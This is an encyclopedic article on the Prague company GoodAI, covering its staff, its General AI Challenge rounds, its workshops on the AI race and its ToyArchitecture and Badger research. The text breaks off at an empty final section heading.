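# GoodAI's researchers and staff: their roles, publications and later careers

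## GoodAI and the people on its staff

GoodAI is a research company in Prague. Marek Rosa, a Slovak programmer and game developer, started it in 2014 with $10 million of his own money and has led it ever since. Its stated goal is general AI, a system that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks. It has had a staff of about twenty to thirty people. Those who wrote its papers, ran its competitions and spoke for it in public included Olga Afanasjeva, the chief operating officer; the research scientists Jan Feyereisl, Martin Poliak, Jaroslav Vítků, Nicholas Guttenberg and Simon Andersson; and Marek Havrda, who worked on policy.

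### From a game studio to a research company

Rosa founded the video game studio Keen Software House, best known for Space Engineers, in Prague in 2010. According to AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), the success of the studio's games enabled Rosa to pay for an AI project personally. The project began inside Keen in January 2014, but Rosa (2015) did not announce it to the public until 7 July 2015, as a sister company of the studio. The usual founding date of 2014 therefore refers to the start of the team rather than the launch of the name.

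Wawro (2015), in *With $10M invested, Space Engineers dev launches its own AI firm*, described GoodAI as a spin-off of Keen's AI research division and put the investment at more than $10 million. Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI One Year Later*, wrote that the company was still self-funded, that he had kept adding money since the first $10 million, and that he meant to keep at least that much in reserve. Rosa was therefore the staff's only funder. He was also their chief technology officer, and GoodAI's *About* says he does research and programming himself.

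MCV/DEVELOP's *Keen Software CEO invests $10m in new AI firm* reported at GoodAI's launch that Rosa planned to bring its technology into Keen's games within months. GoodAI had by then released Brain Simulator, a visual tool that let users build their own artificial "brains". It had also trained one system to play Pong and another to play a game that gave a reward only after a series of steps.

Sources differ on how many people did this work. In July 2015 Rosa counted 15 computer scientists and engineers and planned to reach at least 30, according to MCV/DEVELOP's *Space Engineers studio Keen launches AI firm GoodAI*. Two weeks after the launch, Rosa was sending a bus of about 25 team members to a company conference in Berlin. In the summer of 2016 he wrote of "a team of 30 researchers", and AI Business printed the same number in nearly the same words, which suggests that it came from the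 company. But GoodAI's company history, which runs to February 2024, gives 20 for August 2016, including programmers. Perhaps the larger figure included everyone on the payroll. The figures support only a range of 20 to 30, and the company did not grow much beyond that. Welcome to the Jungle's *GoodAI*, a recruitment profile from 2021 or later, puts the staff at around 30.

### What they were trying to build

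Almost all AI in 2014 was narrow. In Radio Prague's *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1*, an interview from 2016, Rosa explained that such systems do well only in the domain they were designed for. In *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018), an interview for Charles University, Afanasjeva gave the example of a program that had recently beaten the world's best Go players and a successor that had taught itself the game without any human examples. Neither could easily apply its skill to anything else. A general system would be able to do that, and it would also cope with problems its designers hadn't had in mind. A text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, stresses this second ability in defining general AI. The same text lists GoodAI, a small firm, beside DeepMind and OpenAI among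 the main organisations pursuing general AI.

The Go programs, like most of the systems GoodAI's researchers worked on, were neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). That output becomes an input to other units. At first the weights are arbitrary and the network's answers are useless. During training, a procedure compares each answer with the correct one, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. After enough repetitions the answers become good, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. Afanasjeva told Velinger that the technology dates back to the 1940s but took off only when graphics processors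 and large amounts of data became available.

She also named the weakness that GoodAI hoped to avoid, which is that a network may need millions of examples to learn something. A person learns from a few and applies the lesson elsewhere, with a brain that by her comparison uses about as much power as a 30-watt bulb. One approach is meta-learning, which is training a system to become better at learning new tasks. For example, ordinary training makes a program good at finding its way through one maze. In meta-learning, the trainer gives the program hundreds of different mazes, scores it by how few attempts it needs to master each new one, and adjusts it to reduce that number. In the interview *Marek Rosa*, Rosa said he hoped for an agent "able to learn how to learn", to which a user could simply explain a problem. GoodAI's *Badger Architecture* also lists learning to learn first among four research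 areas for 2021 and 2022.

In a 2016 workshop paper, Rosa and Feyereisl treated problem-solving as a search through possible solutions and defined intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search, diversify it and steer it towards promising areas. On this view, an agent should learn skills one after another and reuse the old ones to learn new ones faster, without losing any. GoodAI called this gradual learning and planned a "School for AI" to support it, a set of lessons in a deliberate order. Rosa argued that without such a curriculum the AI would waste time rediscovering what evolution and society had already found.

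GoodAI kept the goal of general AI but changed its approach more than once. It later concentrated on agents built on large language models, with a long-term memory that lets them keep information between conversations. Its *About Us* page is mostly about teams of AI agents and swarms of small drones.

### The staff

Rosa divided the staff of 2016 into four groups but did not name any of their members. The Brain group built the learning systems. The School group worked out which skills an AI needs and designed the lessons. Software engineers wrote Arnold Simulator, a platform for prototyping networks whose structure changes as they run. An AI safety team studied how to reduce the dangers of the technology and drafted a plan for the long-term future.

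The names come from several sources. GoodAI lists six people besides Rosa on the team page of the AI Roadmap Institute, its initiative for comparing research plans. Havrda is listed on GoodAI's *Team, partners and supporters* page for the General AI Challenge, a prize competition. GoodAI (2021) mentioned Guttenberg's job title when congratulating him on winning a contest set in the game Minecraft, and Andersson's job title appears in the headline of *Unsolved Problems in AI* (Andersson, 2017). None of the three team pages has a date, so the table gives the earliest possible date for each.

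| Person | Stated role | Where and when | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olga Afanasjeva | Chief operating officer | Velinger, August 2018; GoodAI, company page, 2024 or later | Czech and fine arts; public and social policy |
| Jan Feyereisl | Executive director of the AI Roadmap Institute; senior research scientist | GoodAI, institute page, 2017 or later | PhD in computer science, University of Nottingham |
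| Martin Poliak | Senior research scientist | GoodAI, institute page, 2017 or later | PhD in theoretical computer science, Czech Technical University |
| Jaroslav Vítků | Senior research scientist | GoodAI, company page, 2024 or later | PhD in artificial intelligence and biocybernetics |
| Nicholas Guttenberg | Senior research scientist | GoodAI, July 2021 | PhD in physics, University of Illinois |
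| Simon Andersson | Senior research scientist | Andersson, February 2017 | Not stated |
| Joseph Davidson | GoodAI affiliation, no title | About 2022 | Not stated |
| Petr Hlubuček | Senior research scientist | GoodAI, company page, 2024 or later | Computer science and biology |
| Marek Havrda | AI policy and social impact director | GoodAI, competition page, 2017 or later | Not stated |
| Will Millership | PR manager | GoodAI, institute page, 2017 or later | Not stated |

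Afanasjeva came to AI from outside computing. She told Velinger that she has two master's degrees, one in Czech and fine arts from the University of West Bohemia in Plzeň and one in public and social policy from Charles University. She thought the social sciences had been useful because AI research borrows from psychology, neuroscience and economics, and because its effects on society matter. GoodAI credits her with leading its day-to-day activities.

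Feyereisl had spent more than ten years in research and development at universities and in industry. He had been a senior research engineer at Samsung Research, and chief scientist and chief technology officer of an investment firm that trades using mathematical models. At GoodAI, he held the two posts listed in the table. He and Poliak also helped organise the seminars on Badger, the company's 2019 design for an agent made of many communicating units. This made Feyereisl a prominent figure in the Badger work, but none of his known titles shows that he led it.

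Jan Feyereisl may have joined GoodAI in February 2016. A researcher identified only as "Jan" on the recruitment profile at Welcome to the Jungle joined that month. He recalls living and studying abroad, deciding to return to the Czech Republic, reading an article about GoodAI and then meeting Rosa in Seoul almost by chance. This account fits Feyereisl well, since he was a former Samsung engineer with a Nottingham doctorate and was writing with Rosa before the end of 2016. But Jan is a very common Czech name, so the match is only plausible.

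Poliak had worked as a researcher, consultant and software developer. Around 2022 he led the company's part in bringing AI and robotics research into Space Engineers under VeriDream, a European Union project. GoodAI's research staff were therefore still working with Keen's games eight years after the company started.

Guttenberg had the most academic career of the group, and he studied evolution from his doctoral thesis onwards, well before his time at GoodAI. He wrote the thesis in Nigel Goldenfeld's physics group, on cascades in turbulence and evolution, processes that follow the same pattern at every scale. According to the list of former members kept by the group, which is now at UC San Diego, he went next to the James Franck Institute in Chicago and then to a post shared between the University of Oregon and IBM. Academic Tree, a database that its users help to correct, places him at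 Illinois in 2009 in its entry *Nicholas R. Guttenberg, Ph.D*. By 2019 he was at the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo, where he and Nathaniel Virgo led a study that connected biological evolution with machine learning, according to Tokyo Tech News.

In posts from February 2019 and January 2021, GoodAI called Havrda its AI Policy & Social Impact Director. At the time of the first post, he had been chairing a subcommittee at the World Government Summit. The institute's page lists him as "Strategy Advisor", but GoodAI misspelt his surname there as "Hvarda", which suggests that nobody checked the list very closely.

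### Titles and ideas

A staff page is decent evidence that a person held a title on a certain date, but weaker evidence of when the job began or ended. Guttenberg was in Tokyo in 2019 and at GoodAI in July 2021. He could have changed jobs at any point in between, or held both posts for a while.

Several pages that make the same claim are not always independent sources. GoodAI's own site and Welcome to the Jungle use the same sentence to describe Afanasjeva as an "AI evangelist" with a background in arts and social sciences, so the description evidently comes from a single source. Her interview with Velinger is better evidence of her background, because she named her degrees and universities herself.

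It is also hard to tell the researchers' work apart by their job titles. Six of the ten people in the table were senior research scientists, including a theoretical computer scientist, a physicist and a man trained partly in biology. Even where the titles differ, the division of labour can be unclear. Welcome to the Jungle describes Afanasjeva as the leader of the General AI Challenge, while GoodAI lists Havrda under the organisers as its "Challenge Ambassador". Afanasjeva may have managed the competition and Havrda promoted it, but that is a guess from the wording.

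Company pages are almost useless for establishing who first had an idea. The definition of intelligence as a tool for searching appears in Rosa's anniversary post, where he attributes it to an unnamed "we", and again in the workshop paper that he and Feyereisl signed. In a footnote to that paper, they thank "the entire GoodAI team" for work "without which none of this would be possible". The definition may have come from either of them, or from someone in the Brain group whom Rosa never named in print. Signed technical work narrows the possibilities somewhat, since an author has at least put their name to the argument. Andersson's list of unsolved problems is an early example with a single author.

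## Competitions, roadmaps and public statements

GoodAI's public programmes are easier to attribute to individuals than its ideas, because staff signed the reports and rules. The AI Roadmap Institute and the General AI Challenge began within three months of each other. Feyereisl directed the institute, and Afanasjeva directed the challenge.

### The AI Roadmap Institute

GoodAI used the word "roadmap" for a plan that lists the skills an AI needs and the order in which to build them. Other research groups had their own plans, written in different terms. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, Rosa and Feyereisl proposed an institute that would translate these plans into a common vocabulary and compare them, so that researchers could see where the plans agreed, where they differed and which stages still lacked a solution. According to GoodAI's *Events*, the company presented the institute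 at a workshop in Barcelona on 8 December 2016. In a conference abstract, Rosa added a second kind of roadmap, about keeping humanity safe and about the years after general AI arrives. He also promised a single, constantly revised visual summary of the field.

As a brief example, Rosa and Feyereisl compared GoodAI's School for AI with CommAI-env, a training environment by researchers at Facebook. In the School, an agent sees a simulated world, while in CommAI-env it only exchanges messages with a teacher. They suspected that the message-only approach would make it harder to tell easy tasks from difficult ones. GoodAI nevertheless built its first competition on CommAI-env within months.

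The institute's listed team was Rosa, Feyereisl, Poliak, Andersson, Afanasjeva, Havrda and Millership. All of them worked for GoodAI, although it called the institute independent. The outsiders GoodAI named were advisers and collaborators: José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, Julian Togelius and Brenden Lake of New York University, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and Ryota Kanai, who runs the Tokyo company Araya.

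GoodAI's *Proposals*, the institute's list of its own publications, has only three entries. Two are about the AI race, and none appears from its title to be the promised map of the whole field. The institute seems to have done more work on the race than on comparing research plans.

### Round one: gradual learning

Rosa announced the General AI Challenge on 15 February 2017 and pledged $5 million in prizes over several years. In an interview at the launch, RE•WORK (2017) introduced Afanasjeva as the Challenge's director, which suggests that she, rather than Havrda, managed it. Quartz reported that the tasks followed a framework by Tomas Mikolov, Marco Baroni and other researchers at Facebook. Microsoft gave the entrants free computing time. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) wrote that he also hoped to find new colleagues among the entrants.

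The first round of the General AI Challenge offered $50,000 for an agent capable of gradual learning, or for a promising idea of how to build one. *General AI Challenge Round One* (2017), by Feyereisl, Matěj Nikl, Poliak, Martin Stránský and Michal Vlasák, explained the rules. It credited the public set of tasks to Poliak, Stránský, Vlasák, Jan Šinkora and Přemek Páška.

At each step the environment sends the agent one byte of data, roughly a single character, and a reward of −1, 0 or 1. The agent answers with one byte. Nobody tells it what the task is or that the task has changed. The tasks form a curriculum of increasing difficulty. In one of the simplest, the right answer is always the same character, picked at random at the start. In later ones, the agent has to judge whether a string of characters obeys a grammatical rule.

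Every task comes in many versions, called instances. An agent solves an instance by collecting a required number of positive rewards with no negative one in between. The attempt counts as a success only if the agent does this within a soft limit of steps. After that limit, it can keep exploring and perhaps learn something useful until it reaches a hard limit and the environment moves on to another instance. After enough successes in a row, the agent goes on to the next task. It has 24 hours on the organisers' hardware to finish the whole curriculum.

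The score is the total number of steps, including those spent on failed attempts, and the lowest score wins. Feyereisl and colleagues wrote it as ρ(α, C), for an agent α and a curriculum C. The agent also had to meet two further conditions. The first is a test of gradual learning: an agent that has learned tasks 1 and 2 must solve task 3 in fewer steps than the same agent without that experience. In symbols, with subscripts for the tasks already learned,

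ρ(α₁₂, T₃) < ρ(α, T₃).

The second is a test for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a system is trained on a new one. When task 2 returns after task 3, the agent may take no more than a constant c times as many steps as it needed before task 3:

ρ(α₁₂₃, T₂) ≤ c · ρ(α₁₂, T₂).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh agent needs 10,000 steps for task 3, while a copy that has learned tasks 1 and 2 needs 4,000. The copy passes the first test. Suppose also that the copy could solve task 2 again in 500 steps before it met task 3, and that c is 2. When task 2 comes back, the limit is 2 × 500 = 1,000 steps, so the copy passes if it takes 800 and fails if it takes 3,000.

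Feyereisl and colleagues warned that passing the first test shows only that the agent does better on later tasks after solving earlier ones, which does not prove gradual learning. The early tasks might, for example, have just taught it which characters the environment tends to accept. The second test can also be too lenient, because the definition puts no upper bound on c. If c were 100, the agent in the example could spend 50,000 steps on a task that used to take it 500 and still pass.

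It was also unclear how to order the tasks. Feyereisl and colleagues suggested a measure from physics, based on how much information about the past an ideal predictor has to store. They drew diagrams for a few tasks but left the calculations for later.

The programmer Frank Buss raised a more practical objection in the comments under Rosa's announcement. He had tried the simplest task and failed, and he predicted that nobody would write a program that solved all the tasks. He doubted that an agent could learn a concept such as addition from small tasks and a reward signal alone. Poliak replied that GoodAI had tried the curriculum on people, and that some never got past the first tasks but each task had been solved by at least one person. He agreed that designing the curriculum was half of the problem, and admitted that GoodAI had no sequence of small tasks leading to its hardest published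 examples.

Buss's prediction was right. Rosa (2017) reports in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 sent in entries, eight of which included a working agent. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that no agent finished the secret evaluation curriculum and that the best solved almost 25% of its tasks. Some agents spent the full 24 hours on the first task. GoodAI had made the evaluation considerably harder by adding a scrambler meant to reward general solutions, so the low scores partly reflect the design of the test.

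GoodAI therefore kept the $30,000 set aside for the best agents. A jury that included Mikolov, Yampolskiy and GoodAI staff also declined to name a winner in the other category, best idea. It split the second prize of $7,000 among four finalists: Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher. Ipp, who received the most points, also got a graphics card from Nvidia.

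GoodAI decided to use only objective tests in future programming rounds, because the jury had found it hard to judge technical proposals on limited information. It also planned to repeat the gradual learning round in 2018, so it kept the unsolved tasks secret. The repeat probably never took place, since GoodAI later said the Challenge had two rounds, one on gradual learning and one on the AI race. GoodAI later joined the University of Cambridge in another competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which IEEE Spectrum described as a new way to measure progress towards general AI.

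### Two workshops on the AI race

Preparations for the second round started at GoodAI's office in Prague on 29 May 2017. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl, Havrda and Poliak met Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Martin Holec of Masaryk University. All six signed the resulting report.

In *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues expected the first general AI to improve so quickly that its owner's competitors could hardly catch up. Developers would then have a strong reason to hurry, and might cut safety work first because it is slow. Their report includes a roadmap that starts when a hypothetical company builds the first general AI. Each branch is a decision by the company, a government or some other actor, and traffic-light colours mark how good or bad the outcome is.

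Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested that competitors start by cooperating where little is at stake, such as on training researchers, and build trust from there. They also proposed an "AI safety helpline" that would let developers get help anonymously, without revealing what they were working on or losing their lead. But they warned that some forms of cooperation that look sensible might make AI less safe, and called for more research on this.

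The second workshop took place at Araya's office in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Its 14 participants included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Nicholas Guttenberg, then at Araya. Guttenberg therefore knew people at GoodAI years before his first recorded role there.

Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote the report, were less certain than the Prague group that the winner would take everything. They also considered an outcome in which several developers advance at a similar speed, as the United States and the Soviet Union did early in the space race. Their working assumption was that companies in 2017 were competing over narrow AI, and that a winner-takes-all race might begin in perhaps 15 years. This matters for policy because, if the leader's advantage is temporary, coming second is tolerable and developers have less reason to cut corners.

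### Round two: "Solving the AI Race"

The second round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and offered $15,000. Entrants had to propose ways to stop developers in an AI race from neglecting safety or breaking agreements to deploy sooner, and to stop a small group from keeping the benefits for itself. They did not need to write any code. They sent a summary of up to two pages and could attach a longer text, according to Danaylov (2018), in *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*. Yampolskiy told Danaylov that researchers in a race give up doing the work properly in favor of "getting it done right now".

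GoodAI's staff read all 59 entries and made an anonymous shortlist. GoodAI named five judges: Yampolskiy, Rosa, Danit Gal of Keio University, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft and the investor Rodolfo Rosini. They gave each proposal 0 to 3 points for likely impact, feasibility, acceptability to the parties involved, ethics and novelty.

| Prize | Entrants | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | Ways to mitigate the problems of the AI race |
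| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | A classification of global solutions to AI safety |
| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | A theory of AI coordination between countries |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | A framework for managing the risks of emerging general AI |
| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | Self-regulation to avoid races |
| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | A guild of AI engineers |

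GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists Klimek twice, once among the top entries, where his name appears with Denkenberger's biography. This is evidently a mistake, since Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, counted three top entries and three runners-up.

The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa said the next round would probably set more concrete targets and test how well the proposals held up, but GoodAI's later summary mentions no third round. Cash prizes across the two rounds totaled $22,000, less than 0.5% of the $5 million pledged.

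### The Human-Level AI conference

Five of the prize winners discussed their proposals at the Human-Level AI conference in Prague in August 2018. GoodAI co-hosted the conference, and Afanasjeva was one of the main organisers. She told Velinger that the idea was to bring three existing conferences together in one place. The panel on the AI race also included Dignum, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

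The technical speakers took different approaches. Irina Higgins of DeepMind drew on neuroscience, Kanai on artificial consciousness, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber on genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process similar to natural selection. Mikolov spoke about learning and communication. In a survey taken halfway through the conference, more than 40% of those who replied expected general AI within five to ten years (2023 to 2028). People who attend a conference on human-level AI are likely to be more optimistic than researchers in general, and Afanasjeva remarked that many people there were "quite optimistic".

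### Havrda's policy work

Havrda worked on how governments should assess and use AI. He was on long-term leave from the European Commission, where he had specialised in impact assessment, according to his OECD profile, *Marek Havrda*. He also sat on the Czech government's board for assessing the impact of regulation and contributed to an ethics project of the engineering association IEEE.

Havrda used a similar method at GoodAI. The company credits him with a proposal in a European Commission report on AI and society to run pilot projects in which AI models predict how a policy would affect people. GoodAI also contributed to the report's recommendation on tools for assessing impacts in advance. Havrda's *AI compass towards well-being* (2021) cites an estimate that the loss of well-being caused by the Covid-19 pandemic, converted into money, was more than three times the loss in GDP. GoodAI's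 *New Horizons* (2022) describes his work as centred on societal well-being and democratic values.

### Afanasjeva's views

Afanasjeva sees general AI mainly as a means of solving other problems. In a March 2018 talk, *Solving the AI Race* (Afanasjeva, 2018), she called it "the ultimate leverage" for solving humanity's worst problems and for "becoming better humans". Rosa used similar language, so this was the company's position as well as hers.

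She went into more detail in a column for the Russian International Affairs Council, which spells her name Afanasieva. She wrote that people did not yet trust AI with crucial decisions, and that in medicine it only made recommendations. She wanted general AI to make better decisions than current systems and to augment human intelligence as well as automate it.

Most of the column is about values. Afanasjeva argued that programmers cannot simply write human values into a system as rules. She thought an AI should learn them step by step, as children do from family and school, because someone who understands the principles behind a rule can apply them in situations the rule doesn't cover. She also wanted the values to be able to change, because an AI with the fixed values of a past society that accepted slavery would have preserved that mistake.

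This second argument is hard to reconcile with her statement to Velinger, a few months after the round on the AI race closed, that a general AI must behave in predictable ways compatible with how people do things. A robot sent to fetch something from another room, for example, should not break through the wall. But if an AI can discover better values than ours, some of its decisions will presumably surprise us, and we would need a way to tell improvements from errors. Her answer was to put the system on the right path early, with a careful curriculum and long testing in a closed environment, though this leaves open who decides which path is right. She considered emergency shutdown buttons useful but less important than teaching the right values.

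Afanasjeva recognised this problem. She wrote that whoever creates general AI will influence its values directly, and that those values could come to dominate everyone else's. She proposed that developers around the world build the technology together and share the benefits. She did not explain how that would work, and invited readers to enter the competition and propose an answer. She also worked on the question outside GoodAI, co-writing *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020) with nine others. The white paper is about coordination between great powers and came out of a 2018 meeting of the nonprofit Foresight Institute.

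### "As fast as possible"

In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2017) described GoodAI's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. A clock in the office counted down the days to general AI. It stood at 3,482 in February 2017, so it would reach zero around the start of September 2026. Rosa used it for motivation and admitted he did not know whether the work would take 3 years or 30. On 10 May 2017, less than three weeks before the Prague workshop on avoiding a race, the institute took part in a session in Berlin called "How to get to general AI fast?"

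By the Prague group's own reasoning, the mission conflicts with the workshop, since a developer who wants to go as fast as possible is the kind who might skimp on safety. Rosa argued for speed on the grounds that every day without general AI prolongs problems it could help to solve. That is true if the technology works as he hoped, but any competitor can make the same argument, and if all of them act on it, they will end up racing each other.

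Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership partly conceded the point in their Tokyo report. They wrote that a race can develop whatever the actors' motives are, and their first example was actors who want to build powerful AI "as fast as possible to help humanity". That is almost GoodAI's mission statement, although they did not mention the company there. They proposed managing the race rather than avoiding it. They argued that competition can focus people and bring out the best solutions, while openness about goals builds the trust needed for cooperation. They planned to drop "avoidance" from the title of the second round, and did. Millership later told VentureBeat that the aim was "safe general AI", still as fast as possible.

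The added word makes the mission consistent if safety takes priority over speed. However, neither workshop report gives a condition under which GoodAI would slow down. The company's small size does little to excuse this, because Rosa and colleagues themselves thought it possible that a few key insights would decide the race and that a small group could find them.

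## Technical papers and experiments

GoodAI's technical papers begin with a plan, Rosa and Feyereisl's *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It sets out the company's view of intelligence at length and describes five stages of development, ending with a system that does most tasks as well as most humans. Rosa and Feyereisl also admit that gradual learning could hold an agent back, just as a child who already knows how to walk has little reason to look for a way to fly.

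### ToyArchitecture

*ToyArchitecture*, by Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019), describes a complete design with working code. They wanted a system simple enough for a researcher to inspect what it had learned. It consists of layers of units called experts, which learn from unlabelled data. Each expert in the bottom layer receives only part of the input, such as one area of an image. It sorts this input into a fixed number of typical patterns and records which patterns tend to follow one another. It then passes a summary to the layer above, where another expert does the same over longer stretches of time. The upper expert also sends down information about the wider sequence, which helps the lower one predict what comes next.

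One experiment used a recording of a voice speaking the numbers from one to nine. The researchers first trained a single expert, with 80 patterns and sequences three steps long, then fed its predictions back to it as input so that it had to generate the recording from what it had learned. It almost reproduced two of the words, but repeated them in a loop. The words are separated by near-silence, and an expert that stores only the last couple of steps has no record of which word came before the pause.

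The researchers then stacked two more experts on top. These had no separate pattern for silence, which is useless for predicting the next number. With their guidance, the bottom expert replayed the whole recording correctly. The system only had to memorise one recording, so the test is evidence that guidance from higher experts works, but not that the system could understand speech. The other four experiments were also small. In one, two experts watching a game of Pong divided the picture between them, with one learning the ball and the other the paddle.

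Vítků and colleagues wrote that ToyArchitecture performed far worse than comparable deep learning systems. They thought the biggest practical problem was that an expert had no efficient way to make other experts' patterns more useful to it. In an ordinary deep network, training sends the error back through every layer, so the lower layers learn patterns that are more useful to the upper ones. In ToyArchitecture, the upper experts could only use the patterns the lower ones had already found. Experts in the same layer also coordinated poorly. The researchers did not know whether the design could ever support abstract reasoning.

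The journal PLOS ONE published the work in May 2020, according to GoodAI. By then the company had moved on to Badger.

### How Badger works

Badger also builds an agent out of experts, but the researchers no longer write the experts' learning rules and instead rely on training to find them. In *BADGER*, Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019) named the design after the honey badger, whose problem-solving they admired.

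All the experts in a Badger agent share one policy, usually a small neural network, but each has its own memory. Write θ for the weights of the policy, hᵢ for the memory of expert i, and xᵢ for everything that expert receives at a given step, including messages from other experts. The policy π then produces a new memory hᵢ′ and outgoing messages mᵢ:

(hᵢ′, mᵢ) = π(hᵢ, xᵢ; θ).

The weights θ have no subscript, because they are the same for every expert.

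Training takes place in the outer loop through meta-learning, in which a program adjusts θ to improve a score for how quickly the agent adapts to different tasks. In the inner loop, the agent works on a task with θ fixed, so it can learn only by exchanging messages and updating its memories. The experts may exchange several rounds of messages in a single step. The messages have no preset meaning, so the outer loop has to find a useful code as part of the policy. The experts receive feedback on the task, such as an error or a reward, as another input.

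The experts share one policy to make memorising solutions harder. If every expert had its own weights, the outer loop could store the solution to each training task in those weights. A single small policy has less room for that, so Rosa and colleagues expected it to hold general methods of cooperation instead. Sharing also makes the agent easy to enlarge, because a new expert is a copy of an existing one and needs no retraining.

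Because the experts have identical policies, any two that start with the same memory and always receive the same input will give the same output at every step, so adding more of them doesn't help. To make them differ, the team tried starting them with different random memories, giving each an identifying label, sending them different inputs, and adding a term to the training score that encouraged variety. Once their memories differ, experts with the same policy can give different outputs and take on different roles.

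### The guessing game

Rosa and colleagues tested Badger mainly on a guessing game. The agent has to find hidden numbers, and after each guess it receives an error that measures how far off it was. Suppose the hidden number is 3 and the error is the square of the difference. A guess of 0 gives an error of 9, so the answer could be 3 or −3. A guess of 1 then gives an error of 4, which rules out −3. An agent that remembers both results can work out the answer, although it needs more guesses when there are several numbers and only one overall error.

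In the first version the agent had three experts, and only one of them received the error, so it had to pass the information on for the others to help. The outer loop scored only the agent's final guess. The trained agent's output swung up and down until it hit the target at step 20, the last step. When the team instead trained the agent to get close as fast as possible, its output moved straight towards the target and stayed there. The agent was adapting with fixed weights, as intended, but the outer loop's score determined how it adapted.

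A second experiment tested whether an agent could handle more hidden numbers than it was trained on. Each output had an address, and the experts learned to send values to particular addresses, so adding an output required only a new address.

The team trained the agent in stages. For the first 10,000 batches of 50 games, the agent guessed three numbers, and the addresses changed only every 2,000 batches. After that, the addresses changed for every game. At 150,000 batches, the team saved a copy of the agent and then trained it on six numbers for another 50,000 batches. In the last 100,000 batches, the number of hidden values varied at random from three to six, and the number of experts from five to 40. Without the easy start, the agent got stuck giving the same average value for every output.

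The final agent still did better than chance with ten hidden numbers, the most the team tried. It also beat the strategy of giving every output the average value, though its guesses got worse as the count rose beyond six. The agent did generalise, but only to a bigger version of the same game. Rosa and colleagues hoped for much more, such as an agent trained on labelled examples that could go on to learn from rewards, but they did not report testing this.

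The researchers acknowledged that all the prototypes ran on toy tasks and had at most about 100 experts, and that the policies probably would not work on other tasks. In his launch post, Rosa called the prototypes "very basic proofs-of-concept". He released code for the second experiment so that others could try it, doubled his yearly funding for GoodAI and planned to hire ten researchers in 2020.

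### Objections to Badger

A reader of Rosa's post, who signed as Maciej M., objected that Badger repackaged an old idea. He compared it to blackboard systems, in which several programs solve a problem by reading from and writing to a shared store. Rosa replied that people wrote the rules of those systems by hand, whereas Badger learned its policy. The reader accepted that the combination was fairly unusual, but still doubted that the agent could create its own goals, since its designers had to specify what to optimise. Rosa agreed that the outer loop needed a goal, which in Badger was the time taken to adapt to new tasks. He hoped the experts would develop further goals of their own, but had no results showing that they did.

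Rosa and colleagues estimated that their approach could easily multiply computation by 100 to 1,000, because the outer loop has to run the inner loop with all its messages to evaluate a policy. They argued that all meta-learning has this problem, and that even a 1,000-fold increase would be worthwhile if it made everyone's later training 5% faster.

If an ordinary training run uses 1 unit of compute, finding the policy uses 1,000 units and each later run saves 0.05. It would therefore take 20,000 later runs of the same size (1,000 ÷ 0.05) to make up for the search, or about five and a half years for a laboratory doing ten runs a day. At the lower estimate, where finding the policy uses 100 times the compute of an ordinary run, 2,000 runs would be enough. So the argument works only if many people use the same policy for many different tasks, and the policies Badger had found were too specialised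 for that.

### Follow-up experiments

Two signed posts from 2020 examined the design's weak points. In *Task Representation for Badger*, Guttenberg (2020) asked whether an agent that keeps its weights fixed has enough room to store what it learns. When N units feed into N others, there are about N² weights but only N outputs to hold information. Guttenberg gave a fixed-weight network a code of 64 numbers as an extra input, then used evolutionary methods to search for a code that would make the network perform a given task.

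With random weights, the network scored 15 at balancing a pole on a cart, where 200 counts as solved. Guttenberg then pretrained the network to respond as differently as possible to different codes, which raised the score to 120. Pretraining also helped on two of the other three control tasks, but all the results remained below the state of the art, and the method did not scale to Atari video games. On a simulated walking task, a code of three numbers worked as well as one of 64, so the size of the code was probably not the main cause of the weak results. Guttenberg concluded that each network had random blind spots, and suggested splitting it into smaller networks that would be easier to cover fully.

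The other post, *Trainability of Badger* (2020), examined why training was slow. Petr Šimánek, who worked at GoodAI and the Czech Technical University, studied a simplified version on the guessing game. The agent first guessed zero for everything, then the same non-zero value for every number, and only then learned the numbers one by one. Between these stages, it made almost no progress for long periods. Šimánek attributed this mainly to symmetry. The experts are interchangeable at the start, and so are the hidden numbers, so nothing in the training procedure favors one way of dividing the work over another. Progress resumed when the experts became less alike.

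Šimánek also found that each extra expert contributed less new information than the one before, and that beyond some number, more experts only slowed training. This limits how much an agent could gain from adding copies. Rosa and colleagues had seen performance on a related task improve even when they used more experts than in training, so the benefit of adding experts seems to depend on the task and the version of Badger.

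### Messages that evolve

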